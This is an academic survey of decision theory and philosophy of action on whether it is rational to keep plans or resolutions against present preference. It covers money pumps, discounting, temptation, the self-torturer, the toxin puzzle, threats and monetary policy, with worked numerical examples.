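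Suppose the fee lowers the utility of every outcome by 0.01. A sophisticated version of the cautious agent knows that she would accept the swap, so refusing to pay is worth 0.984 to her. Paying is worth 0.99, so she pays, although she could have had the full $1M by refusing both offers. She would pay any fee that lowered utility by less than 0.016.

| Way of choosing | Before the draw | If the ball is white | What she gets |
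|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | Pays the fee | No offer | $1M less the fee |
| Naive | Refuses | Accepts the swap | Gamble 2 |
| Resolute, or Machina's | Refuses | Refuses | $1M |
| Wise, if she then prefers $1M | Refuses | Refuses | $1M |
| Wise, if she then prefers the gamble | Pays the fee | No offer | $1M less the fee |

The naive agent pays nothing here, though she ends up with a gamble she had ranked below the certain million. She does lose money under a different scheme. She starts with gamble 2 and, before the draw, is offered a switch to playing safe for 0.01. She pays, because playing safe is worth 0.99 to her after the fee and the gamble is worth 0.984. If the ball is white, she is offered a switch back for another 0.01. She pays again, because the gamble is now worth about 1.137 to her after both fees and playing safe is worth 0.99. Whichever ball she draws, she would have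 been better off never switching.

McClennen's case for resolve is stronger in Gustafsson's tree than in Raiffa's. In Raiffa's tree, only the earlier self gains from resolve, because the later self, who holds a white ball, would rather gamble. In Gustafsson's tree, both selves would gain if the sophisticated agent could trust herself to refuse the swap. Because she can't, she pays the fee before she draws. If she then draws a white ball, she has $1M minus the fee, while a resolute agent would have the full $1M.

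Allais's preferences alone do not expose an agent to this money pump, since she might be indifferent between $1M and the gamble when she is offered just those two. Gustafsson avoids this problem with a larger tree that begins with a coin toss. After heads, the agent can have gamble 2 for free or pay a small fee for gamble 1. After tails, she can have gamble 3 for free or pay the fee for gamble 4. Someone with Allais's preferences pays either way, provided the fee is small enough. Before the toss, her plan gives her a 0.05 chance of $5M, a 0.50 chance of $1M and a 0.45 chance of nothing, less the fee. The plan of never paying gives her the same chances with no fee. Naive and sophisticated agents both pay, since neither has a further choice to foresee after the toss. A resolute agent sees before the toss that paying is a waste and sticks to the free options.

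### Does the money pump refute resolve?

Gustafsson also gives an argument that involves no fees. He assumes that a rational agent never follows a plan at any point in a tree if she prefers the prospect of another plan available at that point. In Raiffa's tree, the cautious agent breaks this rule whatever she does. If she is going to gamble, she breaks it before the draw, and if she is going to play safe, she breaks it when she holds a white ball. Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are irrational if they can force someone to break a requirement of rationality, so he concludes that hers are irrational.

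This conclusion need not trouble a resolute agent, since she denies that the rule holds at the choice. Gustafsson therefore needs a separate argument against resolve, and he gives one in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), where separability is an explicit premise. He considers how a plan might keep the agent from deviating. If adopting the plan makes her unable to deviate or changes her preferences, then adopting it is an extra option, like Ulysses's rope, that the original tree doesn't contain, and an exploiter could attach a cost to it. She might instead come to care about sticking to the plan, but Gustafsson argues that her reasons for adopting it no longer apply and that having adopted it gives her no reason to follow it now. He treats a missed opportunity to keep something for free as a sunk cost.

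The reply about sunk costs is persuasive when the agent values consistency for its own sake. It is less persuasive against Machina, who thinks that the reason for playing safe still applies after the draw. The dispute between him and the defenders of separability is over whether risks already borne are like sunk costs, and the money pump doesn't settle it.

The argument from sure loss is supposed to show that an exploitable agent falls short of her own standards. In *Advice for the Steady*, Johanna Marie Thoma (2017) argues that it fails if those standards are the agent's preferences between gambles. Thoma thinks the argument gets its appeal from more basic desires, such as the desire for money. But those desires support separability only if the agent also wants her dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts. For any other agent, Thoma concludes, instrumental rationality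 is more permissive than expected utility theory.

### Briggs and Buchak

Buchak's theory evaluates gambles, so its defenders still have to say how an agent should use it in a decision tree. The philosopher Rachael Briggs argued in 2015 that violating the sure-thing principle causes serious problems when choices come in sequence. Such agents can end up with a plan that does worse than an available alternative in every possible state of the world, as the sophisticated agent does when she pays the fee. A defender can answer that the better plan was never really available to her, because she would not have carried it out, and so she has to treat her later choice as a fixed fact. But this is an odd obstacle, since it consists only of what she herself would do, with the same tastes and no false beliefs.

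A resolute agent avoids the fee, but she can no longer settle each choice separately, as the prospector could. If she draws a white ball first, she has to recall what an orange ball would have paid, because she should play safe if that prize was $1M and gamble if it was nothing. In a longer tree she would have to keep track of many such prizes. Briggs objected that risk-weighted agents lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions.

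Buchak replied that these arguments do not show that only expected utility maximisers are rational, though she accepted that they reveal drawbacks of her theory. Her reply seems fair about the loss of a simplifying tool, since a correct theory can be laborious to apply. But it leaves open which way of choosing a risk-weighted agent should adopt. If both are permissible, the agent may either play safe or gamble after drawing a white ball, and the theory gives her little guidance when she needs it.

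### Choosing how to choose

*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025) raises a newer objection that doesn't depend on exploitation. In its example, an investor has to leave instructions for her stockbroker before she knows which investments will be on offer. She thinks there is an 11% chance that the broker will have to choose between a safe investment worth £1M and a risky one with a 10/11 chance of paying £5M. Otherwise she gets £1M. Her instructions amount to a policy, and the numbers are the same as in Raiffa's tree. If she is like the cautious agent, she will tell the broker to choose the safe investment, although she would take the risky one if she faced the choice herself. In Schwarz's terms, the safe policy is choosable but not implementable.

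Pettigrew and colleagues call a decision theory self-undermining if choosing as it requires is impermissible by its own standards. They argue that no such theory can be correct. If it were, it would be impermissible to choose as the correct theory of rational choice requires, even for an agent who could do so effortlessly and without error. Such a theory also leaves the agent with a dilemma, because it favours one option when she faces the choice but favours a policy of taking the other when she picks a policy. David Lewis made a similar point in 1971 about a consumer magazine that rates a rival a best buy and itself unacceptable.

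Ulysses binds himself because the song will change what he wants, and a causal decision theorist who trains herself to one-box does so to affect what goes into the box. Neither explanation applies here, because the instructions change only what the broker picks.

Expected utility theory passes the test as long as the agent's choices give no information about the state of the world. Pettigrew and colleagues prove that the policies with the highest expected utility are then exactly those that maximise expected utility in every decision except those the agent is certain she won't face.

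A defender of risk-weighting might say that the theory covers only ordinary choices, not choices between policies. Pettigrew and colleagues reply that its proponents present it as fully general, and that for every choice between policies there is an ordinary choice between gambles with the same probabilities and utilities. Another defence is to change how the agent updates her beliefs, so that she becomes less confident that the risky investment will pay when she learns it is on offer. She could then keep to the safe policy. But the cautious agent's probability would have to fall from 0.909 to below 0.845, even though the offer gives her no evidence about whether the investment will pay. Pettigrew and colleagues agree that this is a way out but consider it very hard to accept.

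The most natural defence is that the example is contrived, since people seldom face exactly these choices with exactly these probabilities. *Choosing from a point of view* (Pettigrew 2025), a lecture on the same work, gives a more ordinary case. An agent will be offered a bet that pays £10 if a tennis player wins, but she doesn't yet know its price. Suppose she gives the player a one-in-three chance and thinks every price from £0 to £10 equally likely, her utility is proportional to money, and her risk function is again *r*(*p*) = *p*². The bet is then worth (1/3)² × 10 ≈ £1.11 to her, so she will buy it at any lower price. But before she learns the price, that policy is worth about −£0.07 to her by the same formula, so she would rather have a proxy who turned the bet down at every price.

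Pettigrew and colleagues found the same pattern for a range of risk functions when the agent is unsure which two options she will face. With each function, she would prefer to hand the decision to someone with a slightly different attitude to risk. They have no general result, and in some cases a risk-weighted agent endorses her own way of choosing even though it leaves her open to exploitation.

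In an example from Pettigrew's lecture, an agent with the very cautious risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*³ will be offered two bets, one after the other, on a match between equal players. Each bet wins £2 or loses £1. The bets are equally likely to be on opposite players, in which case taking both guarantees a profit of £1, or on the same player. Taken alone, a bet is worth −1 + 0.5³ × 3 ≈ −0.63 to her, so she declines each one and misses the sure profit if the bets are on opposite players. But she would choose the same policy in advance. Always declining is worth 0 to her, while always accepting is worth about −0.69, because she might lose both bets on the same player. Even accepting the first bet, and the second only if it is on the other player, is worth about −0.14.

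A resolute agent can answer the objection by applying Buchak's formula only to whole policies and doing what the best policy prescribes. She would choose the safe option when she faced the investments herself, and her instructions to the broker would match her own choice. But the best policy depends on what else she might have faced. If the alternative to the investments had been nothing instead of £1M, she should have taken the risk. To know what to do now, she therefore needs probabilities for all the other decisions she might have faced.

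## Is it rational to keep a resolution against present preference?

The cautious agent who drew a white ball had the same tastes at 9:05 as at 8:55. People more often abandon a plan because a pleasure that mattered little when it was far off matters more now that it is near. Suppose someone must choose on day 10 between a reward of 60 that day and a reward of 100 on day 12. She discounts each reward for delay, dividing its amount by one plus the number of days she must wait.

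| Today | Value of 60 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 60/11 ≈ 5.5 | 100/13 ≈ 7.7 |
| Day 7 | 60/4 = 15 | 100/6 ≈ 16.7 |
| Day 8 | 60/3 = 20 | 100/5 = 20 |
| Day 9 | 60/2 = 30 | 100/4 = 25 |
| Day 10 | 60/1 = 60 | 100/3 ≈ 33.3 |

Before day 8 she prefers the larger reward and resolves to wait for it. On day 8 she values the two equally, and after that she prefers the smaller one, although she has learned nothing new. Waiting two more days matters little to her while both rewards are far off, because it raises the divisor only from 11 to 13. It matters much more on day 10, when it raises the divisor from 1 to 3.

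The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments suggesting that people and other animals often reverse their preferences in this way. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer accept the experimental evidence but model it with dynamically consistent preferences. So a reversal in someone's choices doesn't prove that there is a conflict between her earlier and later preferences, which is what raises the puzzle about resolutions.

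### Why Strotz thought the old plan has no hold

A different rule would leave the plan intact. If each day of delay multiplied a reward's value by 0.9, the larger reward would be worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81 on day 10, which is more than 60. On any earlier day both values would shrink by the same factor, so the larger reward would still be worth more. Strotz proved that, if the weight on a future date depends on how far away it is, only discounting at a constant rate guarantees that plans stay intact. He suspected that most people are born giving extra weight to the near future and learn from parents and social pressure to plan as if their rate were constant.

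On day 10 the agent applies the same rule as on day 0, but from a later point in time, and Strotz describes her as a different person from the agent on day 0. He compares her to a family of brothers in which the oldest controls the income from an estate and dies within the year, leaving the next in charge. The current head can't count on his successor to share his priorities. He can set up an irrevocable trust or heavily favour certain brothers while he is in charge. Likewise, someone who foresees that her preferences will reverse can bind herself or make only plans that she will carry out.

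On day 0, a reward of 71 on day 12 is worth about as much to her as 60 on day 10. If she foresees that she will otherwise take the 60, she would therefore give up as much as 29 of the 100 for a device that bound her to wait. If no such device exists, she should plan on having only 60. She could get the full 100 by keeping her resolution, but on day 10 waiting for it is worth only 33 to her, less than the 60 she could take immediately.

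Anyone who thinks she should wait has to explain why her earlier preference still matters. Hinchman (2017) asks in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention* why her perspective when she acts shouldn't determine what is rational for her.

### Bratman's no-regret condition

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman argues that people need plans because they have little time to deliberate and must coordinate with others and with themselves. Settling matters in advance helps, on his view, only if people don't keep reopening them. Suppose someone has chosen a play over a piano concert and finds at the theatre that tickets cost more than she expected. Reconsidering might lead her to choose the concert, but it would take time and could upset her other plans. If her habit of leaving such decisions alone serves her desires well enough in the long run, Bratman considers it reasonable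 for her not to reconsider, and so reasonable to see the play.

She then follows a plan that she would have dropped on reflection. But she doesn't prefer the concert as she takes her seat, because she hasn't compared her options. Temptation is a harder case. In Bratman's *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, first published in 1998, Ann enjoys beer with dinner and a good book afterwards, but she can't concentrate on the book if she has a second beer. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book. After the first beer she briefly prefers another, though she feels no compulsion. She has already compared her options, so a habit of not reopening questions can no longer keep her from preferring the second beer.

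For such cases Bratman adds a no-regret condition. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, it requires that at the end of the plan the agent would be glad if she had kept her resolution and would regret it if she had broken it. Ann meets this condition because by the end of the evening she will again prefer the book. The condition doesn't support every resolution. For example, someone who has already been paid for intending to drink a toxin would hardly be glad afterwards to have drunk it.

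Ann's earlier preference now has authority because her later self will share it and, unlike Strotz's dead brothers, will live with the result. But Ann may not care much at dinner about what she will think at bedtime. If she does care and still prefers the second beer, she has already taken her future regret into account. Bratman thinks that anyone who sees herself as lasting through time must have some concern for how things will look later. That seems right, but Ann can have that concern and still want the beer more.

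She would also regret the second beer just as much if she had never made a resolution, so her regret seems to be a reason for choosing the book whether or not she had planned to. Bratman accepts that regret can be misguided, so a further test has to pick out the regrets that deserve weight. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, notes that Bratman later based the condition on an account of what makes an action fully the agent's own. Bratman has also suggested that Ann may be under rational pressure to change her preference to fit the plan. If she did, following the plan would not go against her preference.

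### Holton on declining to reconsider

Richard Holton defines a resolution as an intention meant to defeat contrary desires that the agent expects to have. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible*, he defines weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to those desires. An agent can rehearse a resolution by reminding herself of it and of her reasons for it. She can also reconsider it, which means suspending it and asking again what to do. Holton thinks that rehearsing is often necessary and that reconsidering is dangerous, because it easily leads to revision when the agent is tempted.

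His main example is a young, healthy smoker. She would benefit from quitting soon, but no single cigarette will do her much harm. She can reasonably smoke this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to stop next week, and reasonably refuse it if she has resolved to stop today. Only the resolution differs, so she appears to have created a reason just by deciding. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most find it suspicious because it would let people make any foolish act reasonable by deciding to do it.

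Holton replies that the resolution gives her a reason not to reconsider, which is different from a reason not to smoke. He justifies this on practical grounds, since people who don't reopen such questions under temptation are better at achieving their long-term goals. He imagines a perverse god who punishes every correct long division. People could escape punishment by training themselves to get the answers wrong, which would make them irrational, or by avoiding long division, which would not. Holton thinks declining to reconsider is like avoiding long division.

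Holton finds some support in experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, who offered children one cookie at any time or two if they waited for an adult to return. Children who could see the cookies gave in sooner. Many of the successful ones distracted themselves by singing or playing with their hands and feet, and occasionally repeated what they were waiting for. This fits his distinction, but evidence about how children resist temptation can't show that resisting is rational.

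Holton considers it stubborn to persist with a trivial resolution against a strong and justified desire. For example, someone who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, should give up if she becomes desperately thirsty.

Holton's defence works best for an agent who strongly wants the cigarette but has not yet concluded that smoking it would be better. By resisting, she acts against a desire, and perhaps against the preference she would form if she thought about it. If preference is a comparative judgement, she may not yet have a contrary preference, but Ann does. Once an agent has reconsidered, Holton treats her earlier resolution as one consideration among many, and it may not be decisive.

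This is a serious limitation, because Holton himself believes that temptation usually changes people's judgement. Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* develops a related objection to Holton's later book, which describes a resolution as an intention to act together with an intention not to be deflected. For example, someone who has resolved to turn off the television may badly want to know what happens next. That desire gives her an apparent reason to keep watching and an equally strong one to drop her intention not to be deflected.

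Liberman would replace the second intention with a desire not to reconsider, supported by the agent's wish to be someone who carries out her plans. In *Resolution and Resolve*, Bruxvoort (2023) replies that temptation can overwhelm this desire too. An effective agent also doesn't keep every resolution. An athlete who never departs from a training plan, for example, risks injury. Bruxvoort recommends cultivating a character that isn't tempted. That would prevent the conflict, but it wouldn't help someone already in it.

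Others give the past decision more direct authority. Sun (2023), in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, accepts that resolving creates a new reason to act, much as promising does. But a promise usually gives someone else a claim that the promiser can't cancel alone, and it is less clear why Ann can't release herself from a resolution. The talk *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) compares a change of mind under temptation to a disagreement with another person. The smoker made her earlier judgement when no cigarette was in front of her, so she may have reason to trust it over her present one. But if the earlier judgement persuades her, she no longer thinks that she should smoke. It is also hard to see how this reasoning helps the agent with the two rewards, whose earlier ranking was not obviously a better estimate of anything.

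### Thoma on the preferences that count

Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) examines what standard an agent fails to meet when she gives in to temptation. In its example, someone streams a television show during her coffee break. She has time to finish her work if she watches one episode, but not if she watches two.

| Time | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
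| Start of the break | One episode, none, two |
| After the first episode | Two, one, none |
| After the second episode | One, none, two |

A sophisticated viewer predicts that she will watch a second episode if she watches a first, so she watches nothing, even though she prefers one episode to none at every point. This seems to show that she would do better by her own preferences if she could resist the second episode.

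David Gauthier defended resolve by assessing ways of deliberating instead of single acts. He began with two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. The second farmer will help with the first harvest only if he expects help in return. If the first farmer always does what he prefers at the time, he won't return the favour, so both will harvest alone. The first farmer does better if he keeps an assurance whenever keeping it leaves him better off than never having given it. The viewer's resolution meets the same condition, because even after the first episode she would rather watch one than none.

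Thoma objects that the farmer's preferences stay the same, and so provide a fixed standard for judging how he deliberates, while the viewer's preferences change. After the first episode, the way of deliberating that best satisfies her current preferences lets her watch another. Gauthier also pointed out that a tempted agent may still want to resist similar temptations in future. But even then, she would most prefer a way of deliberating that makes an exception just for today.

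McClennen treats the earlier and later selves as partners who both prefer one episode to none. Thoma doubts that this amounts to cooperation. If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything. She is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that a neighbour has finished his harvest and expects a favour he never promised. If they are the same person, she has changed her mind, and keeping the resolution would be as bizarre as a farmer insisting on helping a neighbour who no longer wanted the help.

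These objections assume that instrumental rationality means satisfying one's present preferences between outcomes. Thoma suggests giving up that assumption. An agent also has underlying desires, such as wanting to finish her work and to enjoy her break, and her preferences may be a poor summary of them. If those desires stay the same and favour stopping after one episode, her preference for a second is a mistake, and it is rational for her to resist it. If the desires change, instrumental rationality gives her no reason to resist.

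The earlier preference then has authority only if it is more accurate, and sometimes it is not. A woman who resolved to give birth without an epidural may better understand what she cares about when she asks for one during labour. The resolution also adds little, because a viewer who never made one would have the same reason to stop after one episode. Thoma allows an exception if the underlying desires support both rankings equally well. Keeping to one ranking would then spare the viewer the boring break, which is worse than one episode on either ranking.

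Whether the agent should wait for the 100 depends on why she discounts later rewards. If she cares about the size of the rewards and nearness distorts her view of them, taking the 60 is a mistake. If she cares more about whatever is close, both of her rankings accurately reflected what she cared about, and Thoma's argument gives her no reason to wait. The reversal is temporary, which may be a sign of confusion, but desires such as hunger are also temporary without being confused.

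### The self-torturer

Following preferences that never change can also lead an agent to a terrible outcome. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man attached to a device that passes electric current through him. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000 (agony). Each week he may try out all the settings, and must then either stay at his current one or move up one and receive $10,000. He can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up and take the money. But he would rather be at 0 with no money than at 1,000 with $10 million.

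His preferences are therefore circular. If he follows them one week at a time, he ends up at 1,000. *What's a self-torturer to do* (2009), an article in the student newspaper The Varsity, reports a talk in which Sergio Tenenbaum used the term "hard-nosed" for the reply that such preferences are irrational and the man must revise them. The reply has some force because, if the money as a whole doesn't make up for the pain as a whole, at least one step seems to add more pain than its money makes up for. But this doesn't tell him which step to refuse, and he feels no difference at any of them.

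Foresight helps less than it might seem to. Suppose he prefers the higher of two settings when they are fewer than 60 apart and the lower one otherwise. Reasoning backwards, he sees that from any setting above 940 he would go on to the maximum of 1,000. He would therefore stop at 940, because moving past it would lead him to 1,000. He would then stop at 880 to avoid reaching 940, at 820 to avoid reaching 880, and so on down to 40. Starting from 0, he would go to 40 and stop with $400,000. But if the dial went up to 1,020, the same reasoning would make him stop at 0 with nothing. It is odd that the right place to stop should depend on the dial's maximum when he has no intention of going near it.

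Quinn thought that the man should choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and keep to it. White (2017) calls this plan-based approach the most common one and notes that its versions differ over what makes a plan reasonable and why the man shouldn't abandon it. Suppose he plans to stop at 15, with $150,000, but prefers 16 when he gets there. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* points out that, under the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, it is irrational for him to stop at 15, because the option he prefers is still available.

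Bratman's condition supports the plan only if one departure leads to others. If the man moved from 15 to 16 and stopped there, he would gain $10,000 and have no regret. But he would have the same reason to move at 16, and at every setting after that, so he might not stop. Yet his plan has an advantage over Ann's. While she is tempted, she prefers a second beer to the book, but at setting 15 he still prefers a comfortable life with some money to agony with a fortune. So he can cite a preference he has now, even though it conflicts with his preference about the next step.

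### Reaching a goal without a plan

The self-torturer may not need a plan. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman apply ordinary means-end reasoning to projects with no definite moment of completion. Writing a book takes many stretches of work, none of which is essential. The writer would often prefer to do something else, since a few minutes' work is unlikely to make a difference. If she always did what she preferred, she would never write the book, even though at every moment she prefers working to having no book at all.

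Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that having such a goal can permit an agent to do something other than what would be best at that moment. Suppose she takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing won't stop her from finishing the memo, but enough seconds will. She has to use her permission to stop browsing while there is still time to finish. She doesn't have to decide beforehand when to stop, and there need not be a particular second at which she must.

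The self-torturer may therefore stop at setting 15 even though he prefers 16, or he may go on to 16. He is irrational if he continues until he is in terrible pain. Tenenbaum says in his talk that the right solution recommends moving up one step if the man will face only that one choice, but allows or requires him to stop somewhere if he faces a series. Tenenbaum and Raffman thus reject the claim that rationality always requires the preferred action, without giving past plans any authority.

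One objection is that the argument may rest on the sorites paradox, a puzzle about vague words. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing grains one by one eventually does. Few people would change the theory of rational choice because of this paradox. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the self-torturer's puzzle depends on it. Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* argues that their case doesn't extend to most vague projects and fails even for the self-torturer.

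The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects* (2016) questions whether people have such goals at all. It argues that an interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree. If every small increase in pain counts for something, the self-torturer can ask when an increase outweighs $10,000, and he needs no permission to stop at that point. This account is plausible for pain but less convincing for the memo, which the writer will either finish on time or not.

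Permissions also suit temptations spread over many choices better than those settled by one. The smoker can refuse many cigarettes, and no single one decides whether she quits. But Ann's second beer is enough to ruin her reading that evening, and the agent with the two rewards chooses only once. A permission that must be used often enough gives Ann and this agent little guidance, unless they have a longer-term goal such as reading on most evenings.

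### Abraham and options that cannot be ranked

*Are intentions reasons* (Broome 2001) describes a case in which the agent doesn't prefer any other action when he reaches the choice. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Broome supposes that submission to God and Isaac's life are such different values that neither option is better, and that the two are not equally good. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to one would make it better. In a more everyday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Kay can't rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course, and adding a seventh day to the holiday still doesn't make it better than the course.

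Abraham can follow three courses:

| Course | Submits to God | Isaac lives | Trust between father and son |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to set out | No | Yes | Intact |
| Set out, then turn back | No | Yes | Badly damaged |
| Set out and sacrifice Isaac | Yes | No | |

Abraham may set out, because sacrificing Isaac is not worse than staying at home. At the foot of the mountain he may turn back, because saving Isaac is not worse than submitting to God, even though the trust between father and son is already damaged. But if he sets out and then turns back, he ends up worse off than if he had stayed at home. Reasoning backwards doesn't settle whether he should set out, since both options at the mountain are permissible and he can't predict which he will take.

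Bratman's planning theory avoids this result. If a rational agent keeps to a plan unless something is wrong with it, an Abraham who has decided on the sacrifice will not turn back just because turning back is also permissible. *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will* (Cohen and Handfield 2010) gives a less disturbing example. A diner struggles to choose among several good dishes, orders salmon, then sees other dishes going past. Keeping the order saves fuss and embarrassment, and a new judgement would be no more secure than the first.

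Broome denies that Abraham's intention is itself a reason to go on, because a mere decision could then make an unjustified act mandatory. He thinks intentions bind people through requirements of consistency. For example, someone who intends an end must also intend the means he believes necessary. So while Abraham intends the sacrifice, he should intend to climb the mountain. But he could also become consistent by giving up his intention to make the sacrifice, which this requirement alone doesn't rule out.

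Someone who accepts separability will find nothing wrong with turning back, since staying at home is no longer possible. Criticising Abraham for turning back requires treating the past as relevant to his present choice. He could take the past into account by following a plan, but he could also simply remember that he turned down a better way of saving Isaac and refuse to settle for a worse one.

### How much each case depends on a policy

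The cases look different if the agents reach their choices without having planned anything. Ann would still have reason to stop at one beer if the book served her underlying desires better. A self-torturer who woke up at setting 15 would still need to stop before long. Their plans help them do what they already have reason to do. But if Abraham had found himself at the foot of the mountain through no choice of his own, he could turn back without having wasted anything. His earlier decision to set out makes turning back objectionable. Even so, he doesn't prefer to turn back, so his case supports keeping to a policy but not acting against a preference.

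The case of the self-torturer gives stronger support for acting against a preference. His preferences never change, so he still prefers setting 16 when he stops at 15, yet philosophers widely agree that he should resist the temptation to continue. A policy gives him a definite place to stop. But if Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, he can stop at 15 without a policy, as long as he has the goal of avoiding terrible pain.

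## Is it rational to do what it paid only to intend?

The self-torturer gains something by stopping at setting 15, because he avoids the pain that lies further on. In other cases an agent gains only from having a plan, and carrying it out is pure cost. The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented the best-known example in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). An eccentric billionaire shows an agent a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He offers her a deal:

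- At midnight tonight, a brain scanner will detect whether she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon.
- Tomorrow morning, he will pay her $1 million if she had that intention.
- Tomorrow afternoon, she can drink the toxin or leave it. She keeps the money either way.

Fumagalli (2021) quotes the remaining rules in *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions*. The agent may not arrange outside incentives, hire a hypnotist or make herself forget the facts, so she cannot bind herself in advance as Ulysses did. Suppose she values the million at 100 and a day's illness at −1.

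| | Drinks | Doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to drink at midnight | 99 | 100 |
| Didn't intend to | −1 | 0 |

At midnight she wants to have the intention. By the afternoon she has either received the money or not, and drinking lowers her payoff by 1 in both rows of the table. Her tastes don't change, and she learns nothing she didn't foresee.

If she is clear-headed, she seems unable to form the intention. She knows that drinking tomorrow afternoon will only make her ill. If she always does what she prefers, she won't drink, and she knows that too. Nobody can intend to do something they are certain they won't do. She can say that she intends to drink, or picture herself drinking, but the scanner will detect no intention and she will get nothing.

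The best result in the table is 100, which she would get by intending to drink and then changing her mind. This could happen, but she can't plan it, because a plan to change her mind is a plan not to drink. Gauthier (1994) argues in *Assure and Threaten* that an agent may be able to do each of two things and still be unable to choose them together. The results she can plan for are 99 and 0.

The puzzle also arises with an imperfect scanner. Wapner (2024) cites estimates that real lie detectors are right 70 to 80% of the time. With a 75% accurate detector, an agent who intends to drink and does so can expect 0.75 × 100 − 1 = 74, while an agent who falsely says she intends to drink can expect 0.25 × 100 = 25.

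Kavka thought that a rational agent could not form the intention to drink and so must do without the million. Of the three claims about adopting and carrying out a policy, he gives up the claim that it was rational to adopt it. Fumagalli thinks the answer depends on how much control the agent has over her intentions. If she could form the intention at will, he thinks it would be rational for her to intend to drink, and to drink, but he doubts that everyone can form it at will.

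### A ride out of the desert

Decision theorists often discuss a related case adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller is stranded in the desert without money. A driver who is good at reading faces will take her to the city if he expects her to pay him $1,000 when they arrive. Once she is in the city, refusing to pay can't put her back in the desert. According to Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an agent who follows causal decision theory knows that she will reason this way and refuse to pay. The driver sees this in her face and leaves her to die.

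Suppose she values her life at $1,000,000, her utility is proportional to money, and the driver is right only 60% of the time. The two policies are then worth:

- Paying: 0.6 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = 599,400
- Refusing: 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 400,000

The billionaire pays for a state of mind at midnight, so someone who sincerely intends to drink and later decides not to gets the million and stays well. The driver, however, tries to predict what the traveller will do. If he never makes a mistake, nobody both gets a ride and keeps the $1,000. Even then, a traveller standing in the city does not have to pay, because she already knows that she got the ride. If she refuses, she will still be in the city, and she will have shown that the driver can be wrong.

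More people probably think that the traveller should pay than that the agent should drink the toxin. This may be mostly because the driver did her a great favour and will lose money if she refuses, whereas nobody is worse off if the agent doesn't drink. To find out whether a plan alone can make an act rational, we have to suppose that the traveller cares nothing for the driver or for fairness.

### Threats

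An agent who makes a threat hopes never to carry it out. Gauthier describes two farms on a lane that leads to the public road. The two farmers have always maintained the shared stretch together. The farmer nearer the road needs that stretch whether or not anyone helps her, so her neighbour proposes to stop helping. She threatens to let the lane fall into ruin if he does.

Suppose shared maintenance is worth 10 to her, maintaining the lane alone is worth 6, and a ruined lane is worth 0. If a sincere threat has a 90% chance of working, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. If she makes no threat, he stops helping and she gets 6. So she has good reason to make the threat. But if the threat fails, she can still get 6 by maintaining the lane herself, while carrying out the threat would leave her with 0.

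The traveller has to pay after her plan has worked and she is alive in the city, whereas the farmer has to ruin the lane after her plan has failed. Nuclear deterrence is like the farmer's case with far higher stakes, since retaliating after an attack might be both pointless and suicidal.

### Inflation and flood plains

Governments face the same problem when people act on predictions of what the government will do. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) give the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody lived there, so it announces that it will build no dams. But once there are houses on the plain, building dams is the better option. People foresee this and build houses. Similarly, the promise of a patent encourages people to invent things, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it.

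Their main example is inflation, and Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, offer a simple version of it. Inflation is costly, but inflation that people didn't expect also has benefits. It can reduce unemployment for a while, and it reduces the real value of what the government owes. Let π be the inflation rate in per cent. With convenient numbers, the central bank's loss is

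½π² − 4 × (π − expected π)

The first term is the harm from inflation, and the second is the benefit of surprise inflation. A small increase in inflation adds to the loss at the rate π through the first term and reduces it at the rate 4 through the second. The bank therefore gains by raising inflation until it reaches 4%, whatever the public expects.

| Public expects | Bank delivers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
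| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | 8 − 16 = −8 |
| 4% | 4% | 8 − 0 = 8 |
| 4% | 0% | 0 + 16 = 16 |

The bank would like to promise zero inflation and keep the promise, for a loss of 0. But if the public believed the promise, the bank could do better by breaking it, for a loss of −8. The public knows this and expects 4% inflation. The bank then delivers 4%, for a loss of 8, because delivering zero would now give it a loss of 16.

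The bank's loss function reflects the public's interests, and the bank's aims never change. Kydland and Prescott point out that the bank takes the whole future into account at every step. It chooses as a sophisticated agent would, but it still does worse than a bank that could bind itself.

A bank that sets inflation every year may also care about its reputation. In Barro and Gordon's model, the public responds to a surprise by expecting 4% inflation the following year. If the bank breaks a promise of zero inflation, it gains 8 now and loses 8 a year later. If it values next year's losses at 90% of this year's, the later loss counts as only 7.2, so the public won't believe the promise. The lowest rate it can credibly promise is then about 0.21%. If it values next year's losses at half of this year's, that rate rises to about 1.33%.

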